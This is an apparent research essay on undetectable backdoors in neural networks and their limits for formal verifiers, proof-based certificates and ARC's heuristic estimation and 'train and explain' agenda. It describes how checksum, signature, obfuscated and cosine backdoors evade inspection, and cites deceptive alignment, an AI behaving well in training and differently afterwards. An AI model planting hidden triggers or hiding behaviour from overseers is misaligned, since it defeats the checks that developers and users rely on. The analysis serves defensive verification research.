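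For example, suppose no inspector as fast as $C$ has an advantage above $2^{-40}$. Then $C$ approves at most about one clean network in a trillion, even if all of them are robust. Even a certifier that wrongly approves 1% of backdoored networks can approve at most 1% plus $2^{-40}$ of the clean ones. A certifier that approves 90% of clean networks also approves about 90% of backdoored ones.

The theorem does not rule out very slow certifiers. If $C$ takes $T$ steps, the resulting detector takes about $T$ steps. So if detecting the backdoor takes $2^{128}$ steps, any sound certifier that approves a reasonable share of clean networks needs about that many.

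In practice, verification programs usually check one input at a time. Researchers report the *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. The same argument applies if an inspector picks one application at random and runs the verifier on it. The verifier never approves a backdoored network, so the inspector's advantage is the average certified accuracy of clean networks. If the backdoor is undetectable, that average must be close to zero.

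The argument doesn't affect proofs about changes smaller than the trigger. In a cosine network with 1,200 units and 64 input values, a step of length $t$ changes the vote by at most about $270t$, so a vote of 0.5 cannot change sign within a distance of about 0.0018. A simple certifier can prove this for both clean and backdoored networks, because the key moves an input thousands of times further.

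### Soundness and completeness

A sound certifier may reject some networks for which the claim is true, while a *complete* one approves all of them. Computer scientists already had good reason to think that no efficient certifier is both sound and complete. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a report on an annual competition for verification programs, describes a set of test problems that encode logical formulas as small networks. Each network has a counterexample exactly when its formula can be satisfied. An efficient certifier that was sound and complete on all such networks could decide whether any given formula is satisfiable, which would prove that P equals NP.

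That older result does not rule out incomplete certifiers, which could reject unusual networks that encode formulas and still approve most of the networks people train in practice. The backdoor argument is stronger because it also covers incomplete certifiers and applies to the typical output of a training procedure rather than to specially built hard cases. However, it requires an undetectable backdoor for that particular procedure.

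### What each theorem excludes

| Backdoor | Clean networks | Sound certifiers that must reject almost all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum or signature | Any training procedure | Those that only query the network |
| Obfuscated | Any training procedure, followed by obfuscation | Efficient ones that read the weights |
| Cosine | Random Fourier features | Efficient ones that read the weights, the training data and the training randomness |

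The checksum backdoor is enough to defeat certifiers that only query the network, and this result needs no unproven assumption. A certifier that approves a clean network after a trillion queries would almost certainly approve the backdoored version too, because those queries are unlikely to trigger the backdoor. SobolBox, a program in the 2026 competition, works only by querying. It samples many inputs, searches near those with the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer accurately describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound".

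The signature backdoor places no such limit on certifiers that read the weights. They can detect the signature verifier and reject the network, while still approving ordinary networks.

Having the supplier write the proof doesn't help the bank with the cosine backdoor, even though the supplier knows more than the bank. Suppose an honest supplier had an efficient program that turned the weights, the training data and the training randomness into a proof that the bank could check. An inspector could run the same program on a backdoored network and its tampered randomness. The program would fail because no valid proof exists for that network, and the failure would reveal the backdoor. But the backdoor stays hidden even when all this information is public, so no such program exists.

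With an obfuscated network, by contrast, an honest supplier can reveal the original network and the random numbers used to obfuscate it. The bank then repeats the obfuscation, checks that the result matches the delivered file, and looks for a proof about the original. The supplier loses the secrecy that obfuscation was supposed to provide, but this procedure shows that the theorem excludes only certifiers that have to work from the delivered weights alone.

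### Whether the clean networks are robust

Suppose 40% of clean networks are robust. Without backdoors, the best possible sound certifier approves that 40%. With an undetectable backdoor, an efficient sound certifier approves almost no clean networks. If no clean networks are robust, a sound certifier should reject them all anyway, so the backdoor makes no difference.

For random Fourier features, the share is probably close to zero at the distances that matter. Goldwasser and colleagues write that learning with random features is "not impervious to natural adversarial examples", though they cite evidence that it may be more robust than ordinary training. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that outsiders can beat the keyholder in these networks. Nearly every application therefore has an adversarial example within the key's distance that anyone can find in a few tries.

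Training the output layer with a certifiably robust method doesn't make the premise true. The method makes that layer tolerate small changes in the hidden units' values, but a small change to the input changes those values completely.

The obfuscated construction does satisfy the premise. A supplier can train a robust network and then obfuscate it, which leaves its behaviour almost unchanged. The clean networks are then robust and the backdoored ones are not, but no efficient algorithm that reads the weights can tell them apart. The roadblock therefore applies, but only to certifying obfuscated networks, which nobody can yet produce at a useful size.

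With a statistically undetectable backdoor, the premise always fails. If the distributions of clean and backdoored networks are within $\epsilon$ of each other, any property that no backdoored network has can hold for at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the clean ones. The relevant property here is having no collisions, so nearly all clean networks must have collisions too. A proof about the weights also cannot show whether someone holds a key, because an honest supplier and a dishonest one could deliver exactly the same file.

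So the argument applies fully only when computational difficulty hides the backdoor and the clean networks are robust. None of these constructions meets both conditions when the network comes from a natural training procedure and the inspector can read its weights. A construction that did would also give its keyholder a real advantage over outsiders, which is still an open problem for classifiers.

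### Training that aims for a proof

Even when the argument applies, it only concerns proofs that someone can find efficiently. A robust network might have a short proof of robustness that nobody can extract from its weights. Similarly, someone who multiplies two 300-digit primes, one of them ending in 7, can prove that the product has a prime factor ending in 7 by showing that factor, but nobody else knows how to find it efficiently. A supplier who wanted such a proof for a network would normally have to plan for it during training, which means using a different training procedure.

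Researchers already train networks to be easier to verify. In *certified training*, the loss includes a bound on the worst error that any permitted change to the input could cause, so training favours weights for which a verifier can prove good bounds. Ladner and colleagues ran the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, on six image classifiers trained this way, using 10,000 test images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

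| Images and permitted change per pixel value | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
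| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Suppose an attacker wanted to give the first network a backdoor with a trigger within 2/255 of every image. An inspector could pick a random test image and run the verifier, which would approve the clean network 66% of the time and the backdoored one never. The inspector could therefore distinguish the two networks with an advantage of 0.66. With ten random images, the probability that the verifier never approves the clean network is about 0.00002. This training procedure therefore cannot have a white-box undetectable backdoor that works on every image at that distance.

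Goldwasser and colleagues extend their reasoning to any future robust training algorithm. The extension is correct for certifiers that only query the network. For certifiers that read the weights, it holds only if the algorithm has a white-box undetectable backdoor, and certified training shows that some algorithms cannot have one that covers all inputs.

An attacker could still plant a backdoor for the other third of the images, but the network already misclassifies about half of those. If the network correctly classifies every image the verifier left undecided, then the verifier found counterexamples for about 11% of all images, and an attacker needs no backdoor for those. That leaves the 6.58% for which the verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample in time. The wide version of the network is slightly more accurate, but more than twice as many of its images are undecided.

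The proofs also cover only the permitted change. A signature in the lowest bits of the brightness values changes each of them by at most 1/255, so these proofs would exclude it. A trigger that turns ten pixels from black to white is outside the permitted range, so the proofs don't cover it. Raising the permitted change from 2/255 to 8/255 lowers the standard network's accuracy from 84% to 57%.

### What current verifiers can prove

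Most leading verifiers work by *bound propagation*, which computes a range for every unit from the ranges of its inputs. For example, a network that computes $\max(0,x+1)-\max(0,x)$ always outputs 1 when $x$ is between 0 and 1. But the first term ranges from 1 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1, so if we treat them separately, we can only conclude that the output is between 0 and 2. That isn't enough to prove that it exceeds 0.6. If we split the range of $x$ into quarters and repeat the calculation on each, the lower bound rises to 0.75, which proves that the output exceeds 0.6.

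This splitting is called *branch and bound*. With enough splitting, a verifier can become complete for many types of network, but the number of pieces may grow exponentially. Better tools also track the linear relation between the two terms, which settles this example without splitting.

α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition with a combination of these methods. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without splitting, produced only 544 proofs. This exaggerates the weakness of incomplete methods, because the designers of several benchmarks removed problems that simple bound propagation could already prove.

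Neural network verification is growing quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. A year later there were 13 tools and 24 benchmarks. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but some of the verification problems for it allow changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers in the benchmarks have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, because full-sized ones are too hard to verify.

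Soundness is also harder to achieve in software than on paper. Ladner and colleagues list one incorrect result for the winner, 94 for the fourth-placed tool and 58 for another established tool. These counts include missing counterexamples, so not every incorrect result is a false proof. Many verifiers also analyze the network as if it used exact real numbers, but it runs with rounding errors.

When scoring entries, the organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. If a verifier wrongly approved a network with a cryptographic trigger, no other tool could find the trigger, and the error would go unnoticed. The SoundnessBench benchmark addresses a milder version of this problem by including hidden counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find and checking which verifiers claim a proof anyway.

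The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check. The bank would then need to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier. This would be especially useful for tools like Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems.

### Proofs of average accuracy

The backdoor argument doesn't affect proofs of average accuracy, because a backdoored network is about as accurate as a clean one and a sound certifier can approve both. The difficulty is finding proofs that are short enough to check and strong enough to be useful.

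In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied this trade-off in networks small enough to test on every possible input. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks gave the right answer for 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible sequences. Each proof combines a program that computes a number from the network's weights with a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. A proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations its program performs.

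| Proof | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check simplified sequences | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Use the full explanation of the network | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for tighter bounds | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs use an explanation of how the networks work. Each network gives larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for every step up, and copies the number it attends to most. For the second proof, Gross and colleagues showed that a network that is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers must also be right on the more complicated sequences built from them. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points.

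The shortest proofs replace parts of the network with simpler approximations and assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. The resulting bound is very pessimistic when there are many small errors. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for a total of 1. In one case, Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately before multiplying them. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the accuracy they could prove was trivial. They suspect that larger networks will often have this problem, because there may be no short explanation of why random errors partly cancel.

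More faithful explanations gave tighter bounds even for proofs of similar length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using the method to grade explanations of networks, which may turn out to be its main use.

None of these shorter proofs would exclude a backdoor. A proof of 95.31% accuracy allows wrong answers on about 787,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, and any of those sequences could be a trigger. If one ordinary loan application in a trillion were a trigger, a proof would have to establish the accuracy to within one part in a trillion to rule out the backdoor.

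The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, doubts that the approach can scale. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to bound every interaction between the parts of a network, including accidental ones, and it is hard to prove that something has no structure. ARC gives cryptographic functions as one example. In a network with a signature backdoor, even a proof of average accuracy would have to show that ordinary inputs rarely contain a valid signature. Everyone expects this to be true, but for some signature schemes there may be no practical way to prove it. ARC therefore works on estimates that assume there is no such structure until someone points it out.

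## What undetectable backdoors rule out for estimates of a network's behaviour

An estimate doesn't have to allow for every possible coincidence. If a digital signature has to pass 128 tests and a random string passes each about half the time, the obvious estimate is that one ordinary input in $2^{128}$ contains a valid signature. ARC wants to turn such reasoning into an algorithm. Undetectable backdoors limit that algorithm differently from how they limit a sound certifier, because the algorithm can be accurate on clean networks and completely wrong about backdoored ones.

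### Assuming independence until told otherwise

A heuristic estimator $\mathbb G$ takes a precisely defined quantity $Y$ and a list of arguments $\pi$ about it, and returns a best guess, $\mathbb G(Y\mid\pi)$. ARC's *Research update* gives the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Before any roots are calculated, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, so the estimate for the sum is 90. If a calculation shows that the digit for 101 is 5, the estimate rises to 90.5, and if another shows that the digit for 102 is 4, it returns to 90. Once all twenty digits have been calculated, the estimate is exact.

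The first guess relies on the *presumption of independence*, which treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relation. Suppose a circuit outputs TRUE when "$x_1$ AND $x_2$" and "$x_2$ AND $x_3$" both hold, and each input is a fair coin toss. Each part holds with probability 1/4, so presuming independence gives 1/16. The true probability is 1/8, because the two parts share $x_2$. The estimator revises its answer once someone points out the shared input.

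The estimator takes arguments as input, just as a proof checker takes proofs. If an argument proves that $Y$ lies between two limits, the estimate should lie between them too. ARC has not settled what other rules an estimator should follow. Its researchers wanted to require that an estimator cannot predict the direction of its own errors, since it could correct in advance any errors it could predict this way, but they found no satisfactory way to formalise this. A general-purpose heuristic estimator is therefore still a goal, although ARC has built estimators for some special cases.

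ARC also requires its estimators to be *mechanistic*. It has not formally defined the word, but the main rule is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), by Eric Neyman and colleagues, describes an estimator that initially estimates the average output of a network with $n$ input bits as 0. It then runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A pollster would conclude that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimator counts only the hundred inputs it tested and raises its estimate to $100/2^n$, unless someone gives it a reason for the outputs. The bank example shows why ARC wants this much caution. The ten thousand test applications gave no evidence about how the network would treat the applications an attacker would choose.

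### Surprise accounting

An explanation may leave something out, and ARC measures how much by *surprise accounting*. An event of probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads carries one bit. The total for an explanation is

$$\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise that remains given the explanation}.$$

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The inputs feed two halves, each with seven AND or OR gates, and a final gate joins the halves. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

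| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as surprising as a coin toss. An OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so knowing that the final gate is an OR reduces the total surprise to $256\log_2(4/3)$ bits. The NOT gates also follow a pattern. In the first layer, a connection has a NOT gate in one half exactly when its counterpart in the other half has none. In later layers, either both connections have a NOT gate or neither does. This makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of TRUE to 78.1%. Describing the pattern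 takes 15 bits, one for each pair of connections, so the total hardly falls.

Finally, wherever one half of the circuit has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Because of how the NOT gates are arranged, this makes one half the exact negation of the other. One of them must be TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE and nothing surprising is left to explain. This explanation is also a proof, but an explanation need not be one. For a circuit that computes a cryptographic hash function, ARC would expect no better explanation than treating the outputs as random.

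The search can also stop when the total matches the amount of selection that went into making the circuit, because there is then no reason to expect a better explanation. One half of ARC's circuit was generated at random and the other half is a negated copy of it, so there was nothing more to find. A search that kept only large improvements could still have missed the answer, because the third row of the table is barely better than the second.

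### Matching the accuracy of sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete target, which is to match the accuracy of random sampling. Averaging a network's outputs on $1/\epsilon^2$ random inputs gives an expected squared error of $\epsilon^2$ times the variance of the output, so $\epsilon=0.01$ takes 10,000 runs. ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can do at least as well in about the same time if it has the right advice.

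To state it, Neyman and colleagues split the network's input into a context $c$ and a remainder $x$. For a loan classifier, $c$ might be an application and $x$ a small random alteration to it. The principle asserts that every architecture $M$ has an estimator $\mathbb G$ such that, for all weights $\theta$, there is some advice $\pi$ of length at most proportional to that of $\theta$. For every $\epsilon$, the estimator then runs in time

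$$O\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{Time}(M_\theta)}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

and satisfies

$$\mathbf E_c\!\left[\bigl(\mathbb G(\theta,\pi,c,\epsilon)-\mathbf E_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\bigr)^2\right]\le\epsilon^2\,\mathbf E_c\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right].$$

With a random context, the advice has to describe how the network works, because there are too many different averages to write down. Without the context, the advice could just contain the network's average output, and the estimator could copy it.

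This version is only a claim that helpful advice exists. The second version, which ARC calls "train and explain", is about finding it. A training algorithm $T$ turns random numbers $s$ into weights. According to the principle, there is also an explaining algorithm $E$ that turns the same random numbers into advice and takes at most a constant factor longer than $T$. The error bound is the same, except that it also averages over $s$. $E$ is meant to run alongside training and add to the advice as structure appears in the weights. If explaining took exactly as long as training, the total computation would double, which Neyman and colleagues consider a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

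The estimator doesn't have to be able to check the advice. Suppose a training algorithm tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. The explaining algorithm can report this, but there may be no short proof of it. This is fine when the person who wants the estimate also runs $E$. But if a bank gets its advice from the supplier, a dishonest supplier can leave the key out.

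The error bound also doesn't require an estimator to account for a rare trigger. If one ordinary input in $2^{128}$ is a trigger, ignoring all of them changes an average between 0 and 1 by at most $2^{-128}$. The bound would require an estimator to account for them only if $\epsilon$ were so small that sampling would take about $2^{254}$ runs. Neyman and colleagues hope for much more than the bound requires. They expect an estimator that matches sampling on every network to far outperform sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

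### Nearly the same estimate for both networks

Let $\mathbb G$ be an efficient estimator that sees only the finished weights, and suppose the backdoor is white-box undetectable. An inspector can run $\mathbb G$ and flag every network whose estimate exceeds some threshold $t$. This is an efficient inspection, so its advantage is at most some negligible $\alpha$:

$$\left|\Pr[\mathbb G(h)>t]-\Pr[\mathbb G(\tilde h)>t]\right|\le\alpha.$$

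The same holds for every threshold, so the estimates for clean and backdoored networks have almost the same distribution. This is true whether $\mathbb G$ samples, presumes independence or uses a method not yet invented.

Suppose that clean networks have a robust loss of 0.01 and backdoored ones have a robust loss of 1, as in the loan example. If an estimator comes within 0.05 of the truth for 95% of clean networks, it gives those networks an estimate of at most 0.06. Because the backdoors are undetectable, it must also give at most 0.06 to about 95% of backdoored networks, where it is wrong by at least 0.94. A sound certifier has to reject almost all clean networks to avoid approving a backdoored one, but an estimator can remain accurate on clean networks because it is allowed to be wrong about backdoored ones.

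The bank can still account for its suspicions about the supplier. If it thinks that 1% of such networks have a backdoor, the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is $0.99\times0.01+0.01\times1=0.0199$. But it has to use this figure for every network it receives, because the extra 0.0099 comes from what it knows about suppliers, and it cannot tell from the weights which networks need a higher estimate.

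As with certifiers, the argument only matters for quantities that differ between clean and backdoored networks. Robust loss may differ with obfuscated networks but probably doesn't with random Fourier features. For the statistically undetectable backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, the bound applies even to estimators with unlimited computing power, and $\alpha$ is the total variation distance. In that construction, nearly all clean networks contain collisions as good as those in backdoored networks, so an estimate of the best collision's quality could be correct for both.

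### A trigger with probability $2^{-128}$

Suppose the bank's applications include a scanned document in which 128 bits can change without anyone noticing. The supplier delivers an obfuscated classifier that approves 40% of ordinary applications. It also approves any application in which those 128 bits match a secret seed. This is a simplified version of the backdoor of Kalavasis and colleagues, without the signature.

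If the 128 bits are effectively random in ordinary applications, the backdoor raises the approval rate from 0.4 to $0.4+0.6\times2^{-128}$, a difference of about $1.8\times10^{-39}$. A test on a million applications would measure the rate only to within about 0.0005, so an estimate of 40% is still accurate for practical purposes.

The keyholder writes the seed into applications that the clean classifier would refuse, and the backdoored classifier approves them all. An estimator given only the weights has no basis for treating these 128 bits as special, so it predicts that almost none of these applications will be approved.

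| Applications | True approval rate | Estimate from the weights | Estimate with the key and an explanation of the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Normally refused, with random bits | $3\times10^{-39}$ | about 0 | $3\times10^{-39}$ |
| Normally refused, with the seed | 100% | about 0 | 100% |

The bank can run the classifier on any application and see the answer, but the estimate fails because it concerns a class of applications that nobody can produce without the seed.

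### Supplying the key as advice

A bank that has the seed can insert it into a few refused applications and see the classifier approve them. Those tests are not enough under ARC's rule against extrapolating from samples. A mechanistic estimator would also need an explanation of why the seed works, derived for instance from the circuit before obfuscation and the random numbers used to obfuscate it.

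The cosine network is simpler because its key is also the explanation. An estimator that assumes independence would predict that adding a vector as long as the key flips about half of the labels, as the fake keys of Collins and colleagues did. Given the real key $\kappa$, the estimator can take its dot product with each unit's weights, find that nearly all the results are close to half-integers, and raise its estimate of the fraction flipped to almost 100%. This matches what Collins and colleagues found once they had made the layers thin enough.

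We can apply surprise accounting to this example. In a clean network, a given product has about a 2% chance of falling within 0.01 of a half-integer, which corresponds to 5.6 bits of surprise. If all 1,200 units did so, the total would be about 6,800 bits. In the main test by Collins and colleagues, the key had ten nonzero entries among 64 input values. Specifying their positions, and their values to three decimal places, takes about 170 bits. The key therefore replaces 6,800 bits of surprise with 170, so a clean network is extremely unlikely to contain such a key by chance.

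So the advice exists, as the first version of the matching sampling principle predicts, and it is far shorter than the network. But if the lattice problems are hard and the key is large enough, no efficient algorithm can find the advice in the weights.

Advice can never overturn a valid proof in this way. If someone had proved that no small change flips the label, there would be no key to supply. But one short string can move an estimate from near 0 to near 1, even if the first estimate was reasonable given what the estimator knew. A certificate based on an estimate is therefore only as reliable as the search for structure behind it, and no efficient search of the finished weights can find an undetectable backdoor. Anyone who has the key, however, can prove that the cosine network has triggers.

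### Watching the training

ARC's answer is to look at more than the finished weights. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk about work at ARC, Hilton (2024) pointed out that an attacker who plants such a backdoor uses a secret key. A defender who knew the key, or could see how the attacker built the model, might be able to find the backdoor.

Hilton's main concern is *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can behave differently later. He compares such a system to a backdoored network whose trigger is some sign that training is over. In ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a longer article on the same work, he accepts that examining a finished model for deceptive alignment is computationally infeasible under worst-case assumptions. But in deceptive alignment the behaviour comes from ordinary training rather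 than an attacker, and the developer can observe all of that training.

Mike Winer of ARC describes its current plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). ARC would monitor training to detect structure as it enters the weights, and convert that structure into advice, so that the advice would include each new fact the model learned. An estimator would use the advice to predict how often the model would do something catastrophic, and developers would then train the model to lower the estimate. One of Winer's reasons for monitoring training is that if an adversary obfuscated a model's weights, standard mechanistic analysis of them "would be hopeless in the worst case".

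Winer's best guess is that the advice should be some kind of compressed description. The difficulty is that a short description can take a long time to unpack. For example, the whole network of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, can be reproduced from the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed, but only by repeating the training. Useful advice might also include longer descriptions that are faster to unpack. Winer calls many of these thoughts half-baked and says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind.

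In the 2022 cosine backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers, so the backdoor is already in the first layer when training starts. An observer who follows every later step sees the correct procedure applied to numbers that look properly random.

Publishing the training randomness does not help. Suppose the explaining algorithm $E$ reads that randomness and writes advice, which the estimator $\mathbb G$ combines with the weights. If both are efficient, together they form an efficient inspector with access to the weights, the data and the randomness. The theorem covers such an inspector, so the estimates for clean and backdoored networks are again almost the same.

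This doesn't contradict the train-and-explain version of the principle, because that version's error bound averages over truly random $s$, and the attacker's numbers only look random. If we count the attacker's method of drawing the numbers as part of the training algorithm, the explaining algorithm also has access to the step that picks the key $\kappa$, and it can copy $\kappa$ into the advice with almost no overhead. So the observer has to see how the random numbers were generated as well as the numbers.

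A developer who wants to understand its own model can arrange this, because it controls the random number generator. A bank sees only what the supplier chooses to show, so it would need some way to certify the randomness. ARC's plan therefore suits a developer worried about what training has produced much better than a customer who distrusts the developer.

### What ARC can estimate so far

ARC's strongest published result concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. They drew all the weights independently from a Gaussian distribution. The task was to estimate a particular network's average output over Gaussian inputs without running it on any of them.

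*Cumulant propagation* passes summary statistics through the network layer by layer. First-order cumulants are the units' average values, and second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how far the units' joint distribution departs from a Gaussian. If the method tracks cumulants up to order $K$, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$ as the network's width $n$ grows.

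For a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time of order $n^2/\epsilon^2$ to reach a mean squared error of order $\epsilon^2$, while the best version of cumulant propagation takes time of order $n/\epsilon^2$. The theorem requires $\epsilon^2$ to be at most of order $1/n^2$ and covers only polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs.

At a width of 256, the best algorithms outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they started to do worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), because nobody has seriously optimised the code for hardware.

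The results for rare events are more relevant to backdoors. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLUs with a test of whether a value exceeds 3, and estimated how often it does. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, they estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would usually contain no such event. The method outperformed every alternative they tried for probabilities down to nearly two in a hundred million.

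That is still about 30 orders of magnitude more likely than a trigger with probability $2^{-128}$. A bigger obstacle than the small probability is that training can create relations that low-order statistics miss. In a wide random network, values are close to Gaussian and a few of these statistics describe them well. But suppose a trained network has three values that are each $+1$ or $-1$, the first two are independent coin tosses, and the third is their product. Any two of them are independent, so their averages and covariances are the same as for three separate coin tosses. An estimate based on these gives a 1/8 probability that all three are $+1$. The true probability is 1/4, and the estimate is wrong because only the third-order cumulant shows the relation.

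The checksum backdoor uses the same kind of relation among whole groups of input values. Tracking every relation among four units at a width of 256 takes more than four billion numbers, before allowing for symmetries, so an estimate would need advice on which few matter. Wu and colleagues expect that estimates for trained or adversarially chosen networks will require access to the training trajectory or to the process that selected the weights. ARC compares the task to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and updating the advice after each training step would be the inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder.

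The guarantee also holds on average over random weights, for inputs drawn independently of those weights. A backdoor breaks both conditions, because the attacker selects the weights and the keyholder chooses inputs to match them.

ARC has made partial progress on networks arranged like those in the 2022 constructions, with one very wide hidden layer and only the output weights trained. The guarantee that Neyman and colleagues are aiming for would hold for any output weights, but it averages over an honestly random first layer, and the cosine backdoor is in that layer. Hilton has announced a public contest to improve the algorithms for random networks, with a prize pool of at least $100,000 for its later rounds.

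### Can anyone find the explanations?

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plans. He thinks the ambitious version has about a zero chance of working. Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC in 2026 as its executive director, has replied to several of his objections.

Matolcsi worries most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. When a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama", it is repeating a regularity in its training data, and no analysis of the weights will show why that regularity holds. ARC's method must accept some such facts without explanation, but if it can also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" in this way, it explains nothing that matters for safety.

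Christiano answers that ARC no longer accepts any fact about pure computation without explanation. For example, the method should work out how much a chess program's chance of beating a given opponent falls when it loses its queen, without playing the games. Only facts about data from outside count as brute facts, and the method should prefer simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, whereas the claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. This position is clearer than the one ARC had in 2025, though Christiano says that separating the two kinds of fact still takes substantial work and is not currently ARC's main focus.

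Another objection is that the search could pursue the wrong explanations. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned what connects them. A search that rewards deep explanations might use up its time rediscovering gravity before it reached anything dangerous. Christiano replies that the advice should now describe all the structure the network has learned, rather than explain selected behaviours, and that the estimator deals with unimportant details by computing for longer. A network with a trillion parameters would come with roughly a trillion parameters of advice.

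He adds that answering a very specific question, one that takes $n$ bits to state, may need another $n$ bits of advice. A question about inputs altered with a backdoor key is an example, and anyone who can state it already has the key. The bank doesn't have the key, so it can't state the question and depends on the general advice to include the key.

Matolcsi also asks what happens if a company builds on a model it trained years earlier, so that ARC cannot observe the start of training. As he understands ARC's position, this could make the plan fail, and ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch. The cosine backdoor is an extreme case of the same problem, because it is inserted before the first training step.

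Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, reduces ARC's agenda to two bets. One is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he considers very likely. The other is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, and he puts the odds of this at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

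Undetectable backdoors show that the second bet fails for anyone who has only the finished weights. An attacker who chooses the key first can create the backdoored behaviour with little computation, but explaining that behaviour from the weights is as hard as detecting the backdoor. The bet can still hold for someone who follows the process that produced the weights.

An earlier ARC article, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, suggests why explanations might be easier to find when nobody is hiding them. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down. Explaining a regularity in the grid may require describing a pattern of 250 cells, so the explanation can be longer than the rules. But such a pattern affects the statistics only if it often arises by chance, and then a search using as much computation as the simulation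 should find it. A backdoor trigger almost never arises by chance and matters only because someone already knows it.

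## Recognising the trigger when it arrives

A bank that cannot tell whether its classifier has a backdoor can still ask whether each application it receives is a trigger. The undetectability theorems do not settle that question, because they concern inspectors who have the network but no trigger. ARC uses the term *static* detection for judging a network on its own and *dynamic* detection for judging a particular input.

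Having the trigger can make detection much easier. With the signature backdoor, someone who can only query the network without a trigger would have to forge a signature to notice anything. But once a trigger arrives, the bank can change one bit of it and query again. The signature no longer matches, so the network returns the original classifier's answer. Almost any other one-bit change has the same effect, whereas changing one bit of an ordinary application rarely changes the decision, so a few dozen queries are enough to expose the trigger.

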